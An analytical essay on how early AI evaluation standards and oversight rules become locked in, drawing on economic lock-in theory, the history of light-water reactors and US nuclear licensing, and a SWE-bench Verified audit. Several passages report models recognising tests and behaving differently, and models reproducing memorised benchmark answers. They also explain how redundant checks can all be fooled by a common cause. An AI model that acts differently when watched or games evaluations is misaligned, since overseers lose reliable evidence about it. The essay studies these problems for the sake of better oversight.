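# How early AI tests and oversight rules become fixed, and whether alternatives remain available

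## How early choices become fixed, and what backup institutions do

An AI evaluation is a test or investigation of what an AI system can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. Companies run evaluations before they release a system, governments run them to judge whether a system threatens public safety, and outside organisations run them on behalf of either. A test, metric, threshold or procedure becomes an evaluation standard when many parties treat it as the accepted way to evaluate, even if no standards body has approved it. Evaluation standards are part of an oversight regime, which is the set of rules, bodies and habits a society uses to keep a check on AI developers.

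Governments and companies are choosing AI tests and oversight rules while the underlying science is young. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, calls AI evaluation "an emerging science and immature field" (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026). Yet decisions about whether to release systems that cost billions of dollars rest on such evaluations. New benchmarks (standardised tests of a particular ability) appear regularly, but systems soon reach the top of the scale or developers learn to game it. Benchmark scores also tend to overstate what AI agents do reliably in real work, and a result can depend heavily on the tools, memory and instructions that the tester gives the system. Some systems now recognise that they are being tested and act differently because of it. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, saw so much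 of this in Anthropic's model Claude 4.6 that it concluded its own tests could not provide reliable evidence about the model's alignment.

Mistakes in a young science matter less if its users can easily switch to something else. How easily they can switch depends partly on how strongly other people's adoption and past spending tie them to an early choice, and partly on whether another test, evaluator or regulator is ready when the usual one fails. Since the 1980s, economists have studied how early choices become fixed, mostly with keyboards and railways in mind. Public administration scholars have debated backup institutions since the late 1960s.

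### Arthur's model of competing options

Many goods become more expensive as more people want them. Once engineers have dammed the best rivers, for example, each further hydroelectric plant costs more, so other sources of power keep a share of the market. Other options have increasing returns, meaning that each new adopter makes the option more attractive to the next, because users learn from experience or gain from using the same thing as others. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, asked what happens when two such options compete. He had worked out the mathematics in a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983).

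In the model, adopters arrive one at a time in random order. Each picks the option worth more to it at that moment and never switches. Adopters can't wait and don't forecast what later arrivals will do. Nobody owns either option or can cut its price. Half the adopters lean towards one option and half towards the other.

Suppose the options are two tests, A and B, for the same dangerous capability, and the adopters are companies and government bodies that need one. Type R values test A at 10 and test B at 8. Type S values A at 8 and B at 10. Each earlier adopter of a test adds 0.5 to its value for the next, since there are more results to compare with, more engineers who know the software and more officials who understand the score. Write *a* and *b* for the number of earlier adopters of each test. A type S newcomer chooses A when

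8 + 0.5*a* > 10 + 0.5*b*

which simplifies to *a* − *b* > 4. Type R prefers A anyway. So once A leads by more than 4 adopters, both types choose A, the lead widens with every arrival and B gets no one else. If B gets that far ahead, the same thing happens to A.

Before that point, A's lead changes at random, rising by one when an R arrives and falling by one when an S does. One test becomes locked in after about 25 arrivals on average. If the early arrivals include three more Rs than Ss, the chance that every new arrival eventually chooses A rises from 50 to 80 per cent, although neither test has changed. Arthur calls such accidents of timing "small events". The outcome is path dependent, meaning that it depends on the order of earlier events and not only on the merits of the options. Where returns diminish, these accidents cancel out because newcomers favour whichever option has fallen behind.

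So far, A's win is arbitrary but does little harm. Now suppose A has 30 adopters, B has 10, and new research proves that B is 5 points better for everyone.

| | Test A with 30 adopters | Test B with 10 adopters | Test B if all 40 had moved to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to a type R newcomer | 10 + 15 = 25 | 8 + 5 + 5 = 18 | 8 + 5 + 20 = 33 |
| Value to a type S newcomer | 8 + 15 = 23 | 10 + 5 + 5 = 20 | 10 + 5 + 20 = 35 |

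Newcomers of both types still choose A, and they are right to, given what everyone else is doing. All would gain by moving to B together. This is lock-in: adopters stay with an option even when they know of a better one, because no one gains by leaving alone. (The last column goes a step beyond Arthur, whose adopters keep for good the value they got on the day they chose. A shared test is more like a telephone network, where existing users also gain when somebody joins.)

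Eight of the forty adopters would be enough to end the lock-in to A. A is now worth 22.5 to each type S adopter using it, which is 8 plus 0.5 for each of the 29 other users. If eight of these type S adopters switched to B at once, B would be worth 23.5 to each of them, A's lead would shrink from 20 adopters to 4, and every later newcomer of either type would choose B. A regulator, a trade association or one very large customer could plausibly get eight adopters to switch together.

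Timing matters a great deal, though. To attract even a type S newcomer without such coordination, B's improvement has to exceed half of A's lead, minus 2, which is 1 point when A leads by 6 adopters and 8 points when it leads by 20. Arthur concluded that a small subsidy to an excluded option achieves nothing, while a large one shifts the whole market to it and drives out the previous leader. A government with a clear favourite does best to support it at the outset. But he cautioned that governments often cannot tell early on which option deserves help, and that exploring many unknown paths costs money. This caution applies to AI testing too. *Nuclear Power Reactors* (Cowan, 1990) illustrated the theory with the history of the light-water reactor, which came to dominate nuclear power.

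### Money already spent and the cost of moving

People often confuse sunk investments with switching costs when they explain why an organisation stays with an old system. A sunk investment is money, time or training that the organisation has spent on one option and cannot recover by leaving it. A switching cost is what the organisation must still spend or lose to move to another option. Only the switching cost should affect today's decision. Whether a company spent one million dollars or ten on its testing software last year, the money is gone whichever test it uses next year.

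Sunk investment can keep an inferior option in use for a while. In *Path Dependence*, a survey of the economic literature, Puffert calls this the most trivial form of path dependence. For example, a firm keeps an obsolete machine because running it costs less than buying and running a new one, and the effect ends when the machine wears out.

Railway track shows how an early choice can outlast the equipment it was made for. The British engineer George Stephenson learned his trade on coal tramways near Newcastle with rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart, and he used the same width for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830. More than half the world's railways now use it, although most engineering opinion has favoured a wider track and none of the early equipment survives. The width persists because wheels must fit the track and the two never wear out at the same time, and because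 each line benefits from matching its neighbours. Spain, whose track is wider than France's, has declined to pay an estimated $5 billion for conversion, a cost that does not depend on what the original builders invested.

Switching costs also affect whether adopters gain by changing tests. Without these costs, seven type S adopters would gain by moving from A to B together. If retraining and new software cost each adopter 2 points, the group would need eleven. If switching costs more than 12 points each, every adopter of A would lose even if all forty moved at once, so staying on A is sensible even though B is the better test.

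### The keyboard

The most famous case of alleged lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard layout. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, traced it to Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who spent six years rearranging the keys of his early typewriter by trial and error because its metal type bars jammed when neighbouring ones rose in quick succession. The arms maker Remington took on the machine in 1873, but sales were poor. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had perhaps 5,000 QWERTY typewriters, and rival designs were appearing that had no type bars to jam.

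According to David, touch typing fixed the layout. It arrived late in the 1880s, and teachers taught it from the start on Remington's keyboard. He names three causes. First, the value of a machine depended on the supply of people trained on its layout, which he calls technical interrelatedness. Second, the whole system of machines and typists became cheaper to use as it grew. Third, typists could not easily unlearn a layout, so the investment in their skill was close to irreversible. By then manufacturers could rearrange the keys cheaply, but retraining typists was expensive, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists. Within about a decade the industry had converged on Remington's layout.

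David thought the result was a mistake. August Dvorak and a colleague patented a different keyboard layout in 1932, and David cites US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which faster typing repaid the cost of retraining within ten days. Competition, he wrote, had driven the industry "prematurely into standardization on the wrong system". His critics showed that the evidence for calling the system wrong has not held up well. His account of how it became fixed has held up better, and it gives a reason to look first at people when asking why a test persists, since rewriting testing software may cost less than retraining everyone who reads its results.

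### Why rules and institutions stick

David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, argued that the economics of keyboards is highly relevant to law. People can coordinate without central direction because shared experience lets them predict what others will do, and changing the rules destroys those predictions. Organisations also rely on common codes and channels of information, which resemble durable machinery because members have to invest in learning them. Unruh (2000), in *Understanding carbon lock-in*, went further and described technologies and governing institutions becoming fixed together. His case was fossil-fuel energy, where he thought this combination obstructed carbon-saving alternatives despite their apparent advantages.

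*Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000), by the political scientist Paul Pierson, gives the fullest account of why politics reinforces early choices. Much of politics is collective action, which succeeds only if many people take part, so people put their energy into causes and organisations that already have support. Public rules also bind everyone, so a company that dislikes a statute cannot switch to another as a customer can switch products. It has to obey the statute until enough legislators agree on a replacement, and in the meantime it hires staff and builds procedures around it. Those who win an early contest may gain authority that they can use to tilt later ones. It is also hard to tell whether a policy worked, or whose fault it was if it did not.

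Pierson also argues that a bad start is harder to correct in politics than in a market. A firm with a poor product loses money to a rival, but a regulator with a poor method usually has no rival, and the officials who chose the method may have left office before its faults show. The designers of institutions also often deliberately make them hard to change, so that opponents cannot undo them after the next election. This can be useful, because a company will not spend money to comply with a rule that it expects to vanish within a year, and a safety rule that any new government can easily drop protects no one for long. Persistence becomes a defect in an oversight regime when people learn something new and cannot change the regime to reflect it.

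David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the resulting dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a society can control it fairly cheaply but does not yet know which effects will need controlling. By the time the effects are plain, industries, jobs and habits have formed around the technology, and control has become slow and expensive. Collingridge did not expect better forecasting to solve this, so he recommended making early decisions that are easy to correct and keeping other options open while knowledge is poor. A testing requirement can follow that advice if the choice of test can be revised. A law that writes one numerical threshold into its text is harder to reconcile with it, although companies may well prefer such a law for its clarity.

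### How often does it happen?

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis accept that history shapes what people use but deny that it often traps them in mistakes. They sort cases by what anyone could have done about them. Sometimes an accident decides between equally good options, as when a whim settles which side a person parts their hair on for life. Sometimes an option turns out worse than its rival, but nobody could have known that when choosing it. Neither case is inefficient by their definition, because no one passed up an available improvement. They reserve the term for "remediable" errors, in which people failed to reach a feasible better arrangement that somebody knew about or could have discovered.

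Liebowitz and Margolis doubt that such errors last, because Arthur's model leaves out people who could profit from correcting them. For the inferior option to win, adopters must know only the value of their own next choice, while someone else knows that the losing option is better and fails to profit from that knowledge. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that in practice, an owner of the better technology would sell it below cost to the first users and recover the loss once it had spread. Where no one does so because coordination would cost more than it brings, they do not consider the outcome a failure, because the critics had not counted the cost of coordination.

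Their best evidence concerns the cases that made the theory famous. As Puffert recounts, Liebowitz and Margolis showed in 1990 that the dramatic claims for Dvorak's keyboard rested on dubious experiments, and they cited ergonomic studies that found an advantage of 2 to 6 per cent. Donald Norman, an authority on ergonomics, estimates about 10 per cent. Even Puffert, who defends the theory, grants that retraining would not be worthwhile. Arthur had tentatively suggested that the inferior video recorder format might have won, but Liebowitz and Margolis found that VHS beat Sony's Betamax because its larger cassette held longer recordings, which buyers wanted. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) concluded that claims of lock-in to inferior outcomes in private markets had no empirical support.

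Defenders of the theory have replied in several ways, though some of the replies do not directly answer the objection. David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, says that inefficiency was never his main interest. He defines path dependence as a property of processes that cannot escape the effects of their own past, and he treats market failure as a separate matter that may or may not accompany it. This is a fair clarification, but it gives up the claim that most readers found alarming. Puffert's reply is stronger. He argues that, in the cases that matter, people choose before they can know the payoffs, and David had pointed out as early as 1987 that lock-in may happen before anyone has learned them. Liebowitz and Margolis would say that in such cases no one made an avoidable error. Perhaps so, but people still have to live with the result, and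 they might have chosen more cautiously if they had expected to learn more later.

At least one case comes close to meeting the critics' own standard. British railways carried coal in small, antiquated wagons until the middle of the twentieth century. The historian Scott, whose research Puffert summarises, estimated that larger modern wagons would have saved about 56 per cent of railway operating costs, with a return to society on the investment of about 24 per cent a year. But collieries and other private owners held the wagons, and regulation obliged the railways either to carry them at set rates or to pay heavy compensation. The savings would also have come only after most of the old wagons had gone. The government nationalised both the mines and the railways after the Second World War, and the small wagons then disappeared quickly. Puffert leaves open whether the gain would have covered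 the cost of changing the law earlier.

For AI oversight, the wagons are a better guide than the keyboard because a rule did much to keep them in service. Margolis and Liebowitz limit their finding to private markets and add that "in nonmarket contexts less is known". Their remedy would also be harder to apply to oversight. The owner of a better commercial test might give it away to early users and charge later ones, but no one would profit from replacing a statute, and few people would profit from replacing a free public benchmark. Their objection is still worth taking seriously as a burden of proof. Long use of an old test doesn't show lock-in by itself, so anyone who alleges lock-in should be able to point to a rival that users know to be better, and show that users as a group would gain more than they would lose by switching.

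### What redundancy buys

A society that cannot easily abandon a standard may still cope when the standard fails if another institution can do the same job. Martin Landau, a political scientist, defended this kind of redundancy in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969), though administrative reformers had long regarded it as waste. He borrowed the argument from engineers, who build reliable machines out of unreliable parts by having one part cover for another. A government that removes every overlap to save money is left with single parts whose failure stops the whole system. Landau saw this redundancy in the design of the American constitution, with its separated powers and two levels of government.

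The engineers' argument rests on multiplying probabilities. If three checks on an AI system each miss a given fault with probability 0.2, and they fail independently, all three miss it with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or once in 125 cases, compared with once in 5 for a single check.

The earlier figure assumes that the three checks miss faults independently. Suppose instead that a quarter of each check's misses come from one cause that defeats all three together. That cause accounts for a probability of 0.05, and the other 0.15 remains independent. The chance that all three miss the fault is then about 0.05 + 0.15³, or 0.053, nearly seven times the earlier figure. Engineers use the term common-cause failure when one cause disables several supposedly separate checks at once. Adding a fourth check lowers the figure only to 0.0505, and no number of further checks of the same kind will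 bring it below 0.05. Reducing the shared part of the misses from a quarter to a tenth would lower the figure for the original three to about 0.026. Spending money to make checks differ from one another can therefore do more good than spending it on additional checks.

Several AI evaluations could fail for the same reason. Three evaluators may use the same questions, or rely on the same description of the system from its developer. A system that recognises typical tests and behaves well during them could pass all three evaluations. Bengio and colleagues note that frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, increasingly use AI to oversee AI, including in safety evaluations. If several checks use the same model to grade results, they all share that model's blind spots.

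Redundant checks also block more harmless systems, so developers who complain about overlapping reviews are partly right. If any one of three checks can stop a release, and each independently raises a false alarm for one harmless system in ten, the three together will stop about 27 per cent of harmless systems.

Redundant checks can also fail because each checker may leave the work to the others. Michael Ting, in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (2003), replaced Landau's machine parts with agencies that have their own aims and prefer to avoid effort. In his model, duplication helps political leaders most when the agencies do not share the leaders' aims. If even one agency already wants roughly what the leaders want, adding more can make matters worse, because that agency may then do less. Reduced effort can cancel the whole benefit of extra checks. If three checks each miss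 60 per cent of faults because each checker relies on the others, together they miss 21.6 per cent, slightly more than the 20 per cent missed by one diligent check. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, describes a similar trap among ordinary users of AI. Each person may reasonably stop verifying a system's answers, but the shared standard of evidence declines when many people do so.

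### When another institution can take over

Few regimes have the resources to run three full checks on everything at once. Usually one test or body does the job, and others might take over if needed. Re-routing means moving a task to another test, evaluator or regulator after the usual one fails. It takes fewer resources than running every check in parallel, but the backup remains untried until it is needed.

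Increasing returns discourage keeping a backup. In the earlier example, before research improved test B, 30 adopters used test A and 10 used B. B was worth 14.5 points to a type S adopter, which could have had 23 by switching to A. For B to survive as an alternative, someone has to make up the 8.5-point difference for every such adopter. Arthur considered having a central authority underwrite less popular options, but saw that it would struggle to know which ones deserved the money. A backup therefore tends to need a funder, such as a government, a foundation or a group of insurers, that values it for reasons other than its present usefulness.

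Whether re-routing succeeds depends on four conditions, and failing any one of them is enough to block it.

1. The alternative exists and has staff. An agency that a statute created but no one funded cannot take over an evaluation at a month's notice, and a test whose maintainers have moved on to other work soon stops running on current systems. This is where early adoption does the most damage to later choice, since skilled people and money tend to follow the leader.

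2. It has access to the systems. An evaluator may need the model itself, sometimes with its safeguards switched off, along with computing time and details of how the developer configured it. Bengio and colleagues list secure access for independent third parties among their research priorities. Without access, the most skilled evaluator in the world can do little more than comment on the developer's own report.

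3. It has authority or acceptance. Authority is the legal power to demand information or to act on a finding. Acceptance is weaker and often sufficient: companies, courts and other governments treat the result as good enough to rely on. A sound test fails this condition if the law names a different one and the officials who apply the law have no discretion.

4. It does not share the fault. Separate offices, budgets and letterheads prove little about this. What counts is whether the reason for the failure is present in the alternative too, and the failure itself is some evidence that it is. In the calculation with a quarter of misses in common, a check that ordinarily misses 20 per cent of faults will miss 36 per cent of those that one other check has already missed, and 74 per cent of those that two others have missed.

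## Light-water reactors and the licensing rules written around them

Most of the world's nuclear power stations cool their reactors with ordinary water. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, few people would have predicted this in the early years of civilian nuclear power, when gas-cooled reactors seemed more likely to dominate the market. The economist Robin Cowan attributed the water-cooled design's success largely to the US Navy, which had developed it for submarines. The design therefore had a long head start when a civilian market appeared, and manufacturers and utilities had already committed to it by the time competing designs were ready.

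### Three kinds of reactor

When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that split other atoms, and this chain reaction produces heat. A coolant carries the heat away to make steam for a turbine. Most reactors also need a moderator, a material that slows the neutrons so that they split more atoms.

A light-water reactor uses ordinary water both to cool the core and to slow the neutrons. Ordinary water absorbs some of the neutrons, so the reactor needs enriched uranium, which contains more of the atoms that split most easily. Gas-graphite and heavy-water reactors lose fewer neutrons and can run on natural uranium. Heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen called deuterium, makes up only about one part in 5,000 of natural water and is expensive to separate.

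| | Moderator | Coolant | Early fuel | Main early backers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light water | Ordinary water | Ordinary water | Enriched uranium | United States |
| Gas-graphite | Graphite | Carbon dioxide | Natural uranium | Britain, France |
| Heavy water | Heavy water | Usually heavy water | Natural uranium | Canada |

Unlike Canada, the United States already had large enrichment plants from its weapons programme, so it could fuel light-water reactors at home and sell the fuel abroad.

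### How light water got ahead

The US Navy was the first big customer for light-water reactors, and it wanted them for submarines. Diesel engines need air, which limits how long a submarine can stay under water. After the Second World War the Navy worked on three solutions: a snorkel, an engine that recycled its exhaust with stored oxygen, and a nuclear reactor. Hyman Rickover, who ran the nuclear project, chose light water before all the comparative studies were complete. He needed a compact and dependable reactor, and the cost per unit of power hardly mattered. The Navy also tried a reactor cooled by liquid sodium, which reacts violently with water, but it leaked and the Navy replaced it with a light-water one. Cowan records that by the end of 1960 the Navy had launched 13 nuclear ships and had 33 more under construction. Its two main reactor contractors, Westinghouse and General Electric,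 had learned to build light-water reactors largely at public expense.

Nobody yet knew which type would produce the cheapest electricity. A 1954 summary of American cost studies put one light-water design, the boiling-water reactor, at 6.4 mills per kilowatt-hour (a mill is a tenth of a cent). It put a fast breeder, which makes new fuel as it runs, at 6.5, the pressurised-water reactor that the Navy was using at 6.8, and a sodium-cooled graphite reactor at 10.3. Theodore Stern, who compiled the figures, warned that even the gap between 6.4 and 10.3 might lie within the margin of uncertainty. Engineers had even less evidence for comparing safety, because no one had run any of these types commercially. They could reason that a light-water core would overheat quickly if it lost its water, while a large mass of graphite would warm slowly. But a 1957 fire in an air-cooled graphite reactor at Windscale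 in England showed that graphite designs had their own dangers.

The first large civilian plant in the United States grew out of a naval project. Rickover had been developing a reactor for an aircraft carrier. When that project was in danger, he proposed a power station as a fallback, since building it would teach his engineers much of what they needed for a future carrier. The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, wanted more research before building anything but lost the argument. The plant opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957. From then on, an American utility considering light water could look at a working plant and hire people who had built one.

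General Electric and Westinghouse next took on their customers' financial risk by offering turnkey contracts, which fixed the price before construction began and left the builder to pay for any overrun. General Electric's Oyster Creek station, announced in 1963, was expected to produce electricity at 4 mills per kilowatt-hour, 60 per cent below the cost the Atomic Energy Commission had quoted a year earlier. American utilities ordered 13 nuclear stations between 1962 and 1965.

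In the reactor market, the companies that could afford to sell at a loss were those already in the lead, whereas Liebowitz and Margolis expected early price cuts to help a superior technology win.

The low prices were based on forecasts. In 1968 the largest light-water reactor that had run for at least a year produced 200 megawatts, while the average reactor that utilities ordered that year was designed to produce 926. The utilities therefore had no good evidence of what the larger reactors would cost or whether they would be safe. A larger core gives off more heat after it shuts down, and by then American regulators had begun to doubt that the containment building would hold if such a core melted.

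Exports and subsidies widened light water's lead. When six European countries founded Euratom, their joint nuclear agency, the French gas-graphite reactor was the only design any of them had developed, and France hoped the agency would spread it across Europe. But American subsidies for European reactors covered only types that had been tested in the United States, which greatly helped Westinghouse, General Electric and their European subsidiaries. According to Cowan, American utilities and European buyers then took each other's orders as a sign that light water was sound. Neither side had much operating evidence. In 1969 France abandoned its gas-graphite design and adopted light water.

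The US Atomic Energy Commission's research accounted for about 20 per cent of federal research spending in the years just after the war, according to the Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study* (2017), and power reactors averaged around 40 per cent of the commission's share. Congress also limited operators' liability for accidents through the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The Department of Energy calls the value of this protection highly uncertain, but estimates that by 2005 it had been worth at least as much as the commission's entire research budget for civilian power reactors from 1954 to 1972. The Act also applied to other reactor types, but it mostly helped light-water reactors because utilities were buying them.

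Cowan cites an estimate that completing a first plant lowered the cost of later ones by 12 per cent and completing a second lowered it by a further 4 per cent, or about 15 per cent in total. Because these gains shrank quickly, a government willing to pay for two plants of a rival type could have closed much of the cost gap that light-water reactors had gained from experience. The gap in customers' confidence would have been harder to close. In the early 1970s six American utilities signed up for a gas-cooled alternative, and three of them were also planning light-water stations. The gas-cooled orders collapsed, but the three utilities kept all their light-water plans and had begun construction on every one by 1974.

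### How the licensing rules came to fit one design

The Atomic Energy Commission issued Part 50, the basic American rules for licensing reactors, in 1956, before Shippingport opened and before any reactor type dominated. The rules came to fit light-water reactors gradually, as regulators changed them over the following decades in response to problems at operating plants, nearly all of which were light-water. Each change may have been sensible on its own, but together they left many requirements that made little sense for other designs. In 1989 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, the successor agency) added Part 52, which combined the construction and operating licences but kept the same technical assumptions.

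A light-water plant, for example, has one large containment structure around the reactor to hold in radioactive material if the fuel fails, while some gas-cooled designs rely mainly on ceramic coatings around each tiny particle of fuel. The developer of a gas-cooled reactor like this could ask the NRC for an exemption from a requirement it considered unsuited to its design, but would then have to repeat the process for the next one. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, has called exemptions "inefficient" and "not predictable", according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

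The agency could still license other reactors in this way, and the extra cost was probably not prohibitive. The NRC proposed a replacement route in 2024, *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors*, and estimated that it would save industry and the regulator between $53.6 million and $68.2 million if a single applicant used it. That is a lot for a small company but a minor part of the cost of a large power station. Light-water developers also had little success. Only two reactors approved under the 1989 process have reached commercial operation, according to American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule* (2026), and both are light-water reactors in Georgia. The licensing rules made other reactors harder to introduce, but they can't be the main reason so few appeared.

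### Twenty years to write an alternative

The NRC issued a policy statement on advanced reactors in 1986. On 4 May 2006, it announced in *Approaches to Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors* that it was considering requirements for all reactor technologies, and the notice already used the number Part 53. The staff planned to ask the commissioners to approve a formal rulemaking (NRC, 2007), but no new licensing rules followed. A 2016 strategy document listed a new framework only as a possible long-term goal. In the meantime, the staff wrote guidance to help non-light-water designs get licensed under the existing Parts 50 and 52.

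Congress ended the delay with a law, signed in January 2019, that required the NRC to finish a technology-neutral rule by the end of 2027. The staff held 24 public meetings on early drafts and another 16 with the agency's safety advisers. The work was technically hard because the old rules drew on decades of operating experience, and some of the new designs had very little. The staff proposed two routes, one centred on risk analysis and the other a technology-neutral version of the existing rules, and the commissioners rejected the second.

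The NRC (2026) announced the final Part 53 on 25 March 2026, and it took effect on 29 April, almost twenty years after the 2006 notice. Applicants may use it for any type of reactor without needing exemptions from requirements written for light-water reactors. Parts 50 and 52 remain available. The law firm Orrick explains in *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026) that the new route is more flexible but requires more analysis, because applicants have to set out how their design could fail and defend their own safety case instead of meeting a list of requirements, as they would under the older rules.

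Change has come much faster since then, helped by a presidential order of May 2025 that called for a wholesale revision of the agency's rules. In July 2026 the NRC proposed aligning Parts 50 and 52 with Part 53. It has also proposed a separate Part 57 for very small reactors, after deciding that no existing route suited them well enough (National Law Review, *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors*). In October it finalised a rule that lets applicants under Parts 50 and 53 reuse evidence from federal demonstration reactors (ExecutiveGov, *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*).

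### Was light water worse, or only first?

Cowan wrote that light water "is considered inferior", and his evidence partly supports that view. In operating records up to 1987, heavy-water reactors performed better on average. When he weighted each country equally, light water looked much better, mainly because of excellent results in Belgium and Sweden, but it still trailed heavy water. Britain's second generation of gas-cooled reactors had also been outstandingly reliable since the mid-1980s. However, these comparisons do not control for differences in regulation, and reliability is only one factor in cost. Canadian heavy-water reactors can refuel while running, which keeps them online longer but does not reduce the cost of the heavy water.

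A deeper problem is that Cowan defines the superior technology as the one that would have brought the greatest net benefit if it had survived. No one can observe that benefit, because light water's rivals never received comparable development. On this evidence light water was not clearly the best choice, but the case for calling it a mistake is weak. Liebowitz and Margolis would ask who knew of a better reactor when the choice was made, and Stern's cost figures suggest that nobody did. There is a stronger case for the narrower criticism that two options available at the time would each have left more room to change course. The Atomic Energy Commission had proposed doing more research before building the first plant, and utilities could have waited to see how the larger reactors performed.

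### The Canadian exception

Canada kept developing and building its Candu heavy-water reactors throughout this period. Britain, France and Sweden also built small heavy-water reactors in the 1960s, but none of them built a national fleet of them. Canada had a federal company that kept developing the design and a large public utility, Ontario Hydro, that kept buying it. It also valued a reactor that didn't depend on American enriched fuel, which gave it a reason to pay for heavy-water plants and decades of engineering whether or not Candu was the cheapest option. Canada later exported the design to several countries, including South Korea and Romania.

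So a determined funder with a guaranteed customer can keep an alternative alive against a dominant rival, even in an industry this expensive. But other countries could not necessarily switch to it. Candu reactors existed and had experienced people behind them, but in 1993 NRC staff were still working out how a Candu design related to American licensing requirements, and no American utility has ever built one. Canada's own commitment has also weakened. Ontario has chosen a small light-water design for the new reactors at its Darlington site.

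AI tests cost far less to replace than power stations. A reactor commits its owner for decades, while a developer can often run a new test on an existing model within days or weeks. A head start like the Navy's should therefore fade much sooner in AI testing. The licensing history is a closer parallel. Regulators built up requirements around the plants they knew, and an optional alternative took twenty years even though nobody had to scrap a reactor for it. AI rules could become fixed in the same way if officials keep adding detail around one familiar test. Part 50 did have an exemption process, though it was clumsy. An AI rule that names a test could likewise let regulators accept an equivalent one without a new law.

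## Capability benchmarks and the software that runs them

In February 2026 OpenAI abandoned a coding benchmark it had helped create and recommended another. It withdrew that recommendation in July. Over the same months METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, kept extending a measurement series it had begun in 2025, although its results for the newest models had become unreliable. Both organisations knew their tests had faults. OpenAI could easily drop a coding benchmark because it reports many other scores with each model. METR's series is valuable largely because it is long, and a replacement would have to start again.

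### How a benchmark gains users

A company releasing a new model wants to compare it with rival models, which it can do only on tests those models have also taken. Every published score therefore makes a benchmark more useful to the next company, as in Arthur's model. Leaderboards, public tables that rank models by score, add some pressure because readers may suspect that a missing company did badly. Researchers cite a benchmark partly because earlier papers used it, and officials and journalists get used to reading its scores.

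Official advice can strengthen the effect. In 2026 government bodies from nine countries and the European Union issued *Best Practice*, guidance for outside evaluators, through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It recommends considering whether others have already reported results on a benchmark, because earlier results help an evaluator check and interpret a new one. This is sensible for each evaluator, but it also steers them all towards benchmarks that are already popular.

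Human baselines make it more expensive to compete with an established test. A score of 60 per cent means little without knowing how people do on the same tasks, so some organisations pay experts to attempt them. METR's contractors have about five years of relevant experience on average, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The organisation that pays them can't recover the money, while later users of the benchmark get the comparison free. The maker of a rival test has to pay for new baselines before it can offer the same comparison.

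Most benchmarks still lose their position quickly because they become saturated, meaning that their scores no longer separate strong models from one another. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* notes that forecasters therefore cannot predict benchmark scores for future systems, since nobody has yet built tests hard enough to challenge those systems. One advantage of saturation is that it gives every user a reason to leave a benchmark at about the same time, which removes much of the coordination problem behind lock-in.

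### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can repair real software. Each problem comes from one of 12 open-source Python projects and pairs a reported bug or feature request with the code from before it was addressed. The model changes the code without seeing the tests that will grade it. The changed code must pass all of these tests, some of which failed on the old code and others of which check that nothing else has broken.

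Many problems in the first version of SWE-bench were unfair because their descriptions were vague or their tests rejected correct repairs. OpenAI therefore hired software engineers to review 1,699 problems, with three engineers for each, and published the 500 it kept as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recounts that the benchmark became a standard figure in announcements of new models. Progress in such skills also matters under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, so the scores were relevant to safety as well as marketing.

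Readers compared the companies' headline percentages even though differences in testing made them less comparable than they looked. OpenAI reported results on 477 of the 500 problems. Anthropic used 489 for one model and all 500 for later ones, and it changed the number of attempts it averaged between releases.

In the six months to early 2026 the best score rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent, and OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures lay in the models or in the test. At least six experienced engineers examined each of the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least 82 of the 138 (59.4 per cent) had serious faults. In 49 of them the tests required details that a correct repair did not need. One problem, for instance, involved changing a diagramming tool, and its tests looked for a function called "get_annotation", a name that appeared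 nowhere in the description, so a correct repair that used another name failed. In another 26 problems the tests checked for features that the description had left out, and the remaining seven had various other defects.

The 138 problems were not a random sample. Good models keep failing problems with unfair tests, so the fault rate among the other 362 was probably lower, at least for faults of this type. The audit shows that at least 82 of the 500 problems, or 16.4 per cent, were faulty. A model that solved only the remaining problems would score 83.6 per cent, and the best score was already 80.9 per cent.

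Some models passed the unfair tests, apparently because they had memorized the answers. The projects are public, and developers train models on public code. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, the model's written reasoning mentioned a parameter that the hidden tests required, which it recalled from a later version of the software. Some of the 31 solutions may not have come from memory, but together they accounted for 6.2 percentage points of its score, slightly more than the best score had risen in the previous six months.

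To see how far this went, OpenAI used GPT-5 to extract memorized details from three other models, made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. GPT-5 had up to 15 turns per problem and could adjust its approach between turns. All three models reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the problem description for at least some problems. Comparing the companies' scores would not have exposed this failure, because it had a common cause: every company had drawn on the same public code.

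The three reviews of each problem in 2024 also missed at least 82 faulty problems. More reviewers of the same kind might have caught some of them. People finally noticed the faults because a strong model repeatedly failed these problems, and no model in 2024 was good enough to provide that evidence.

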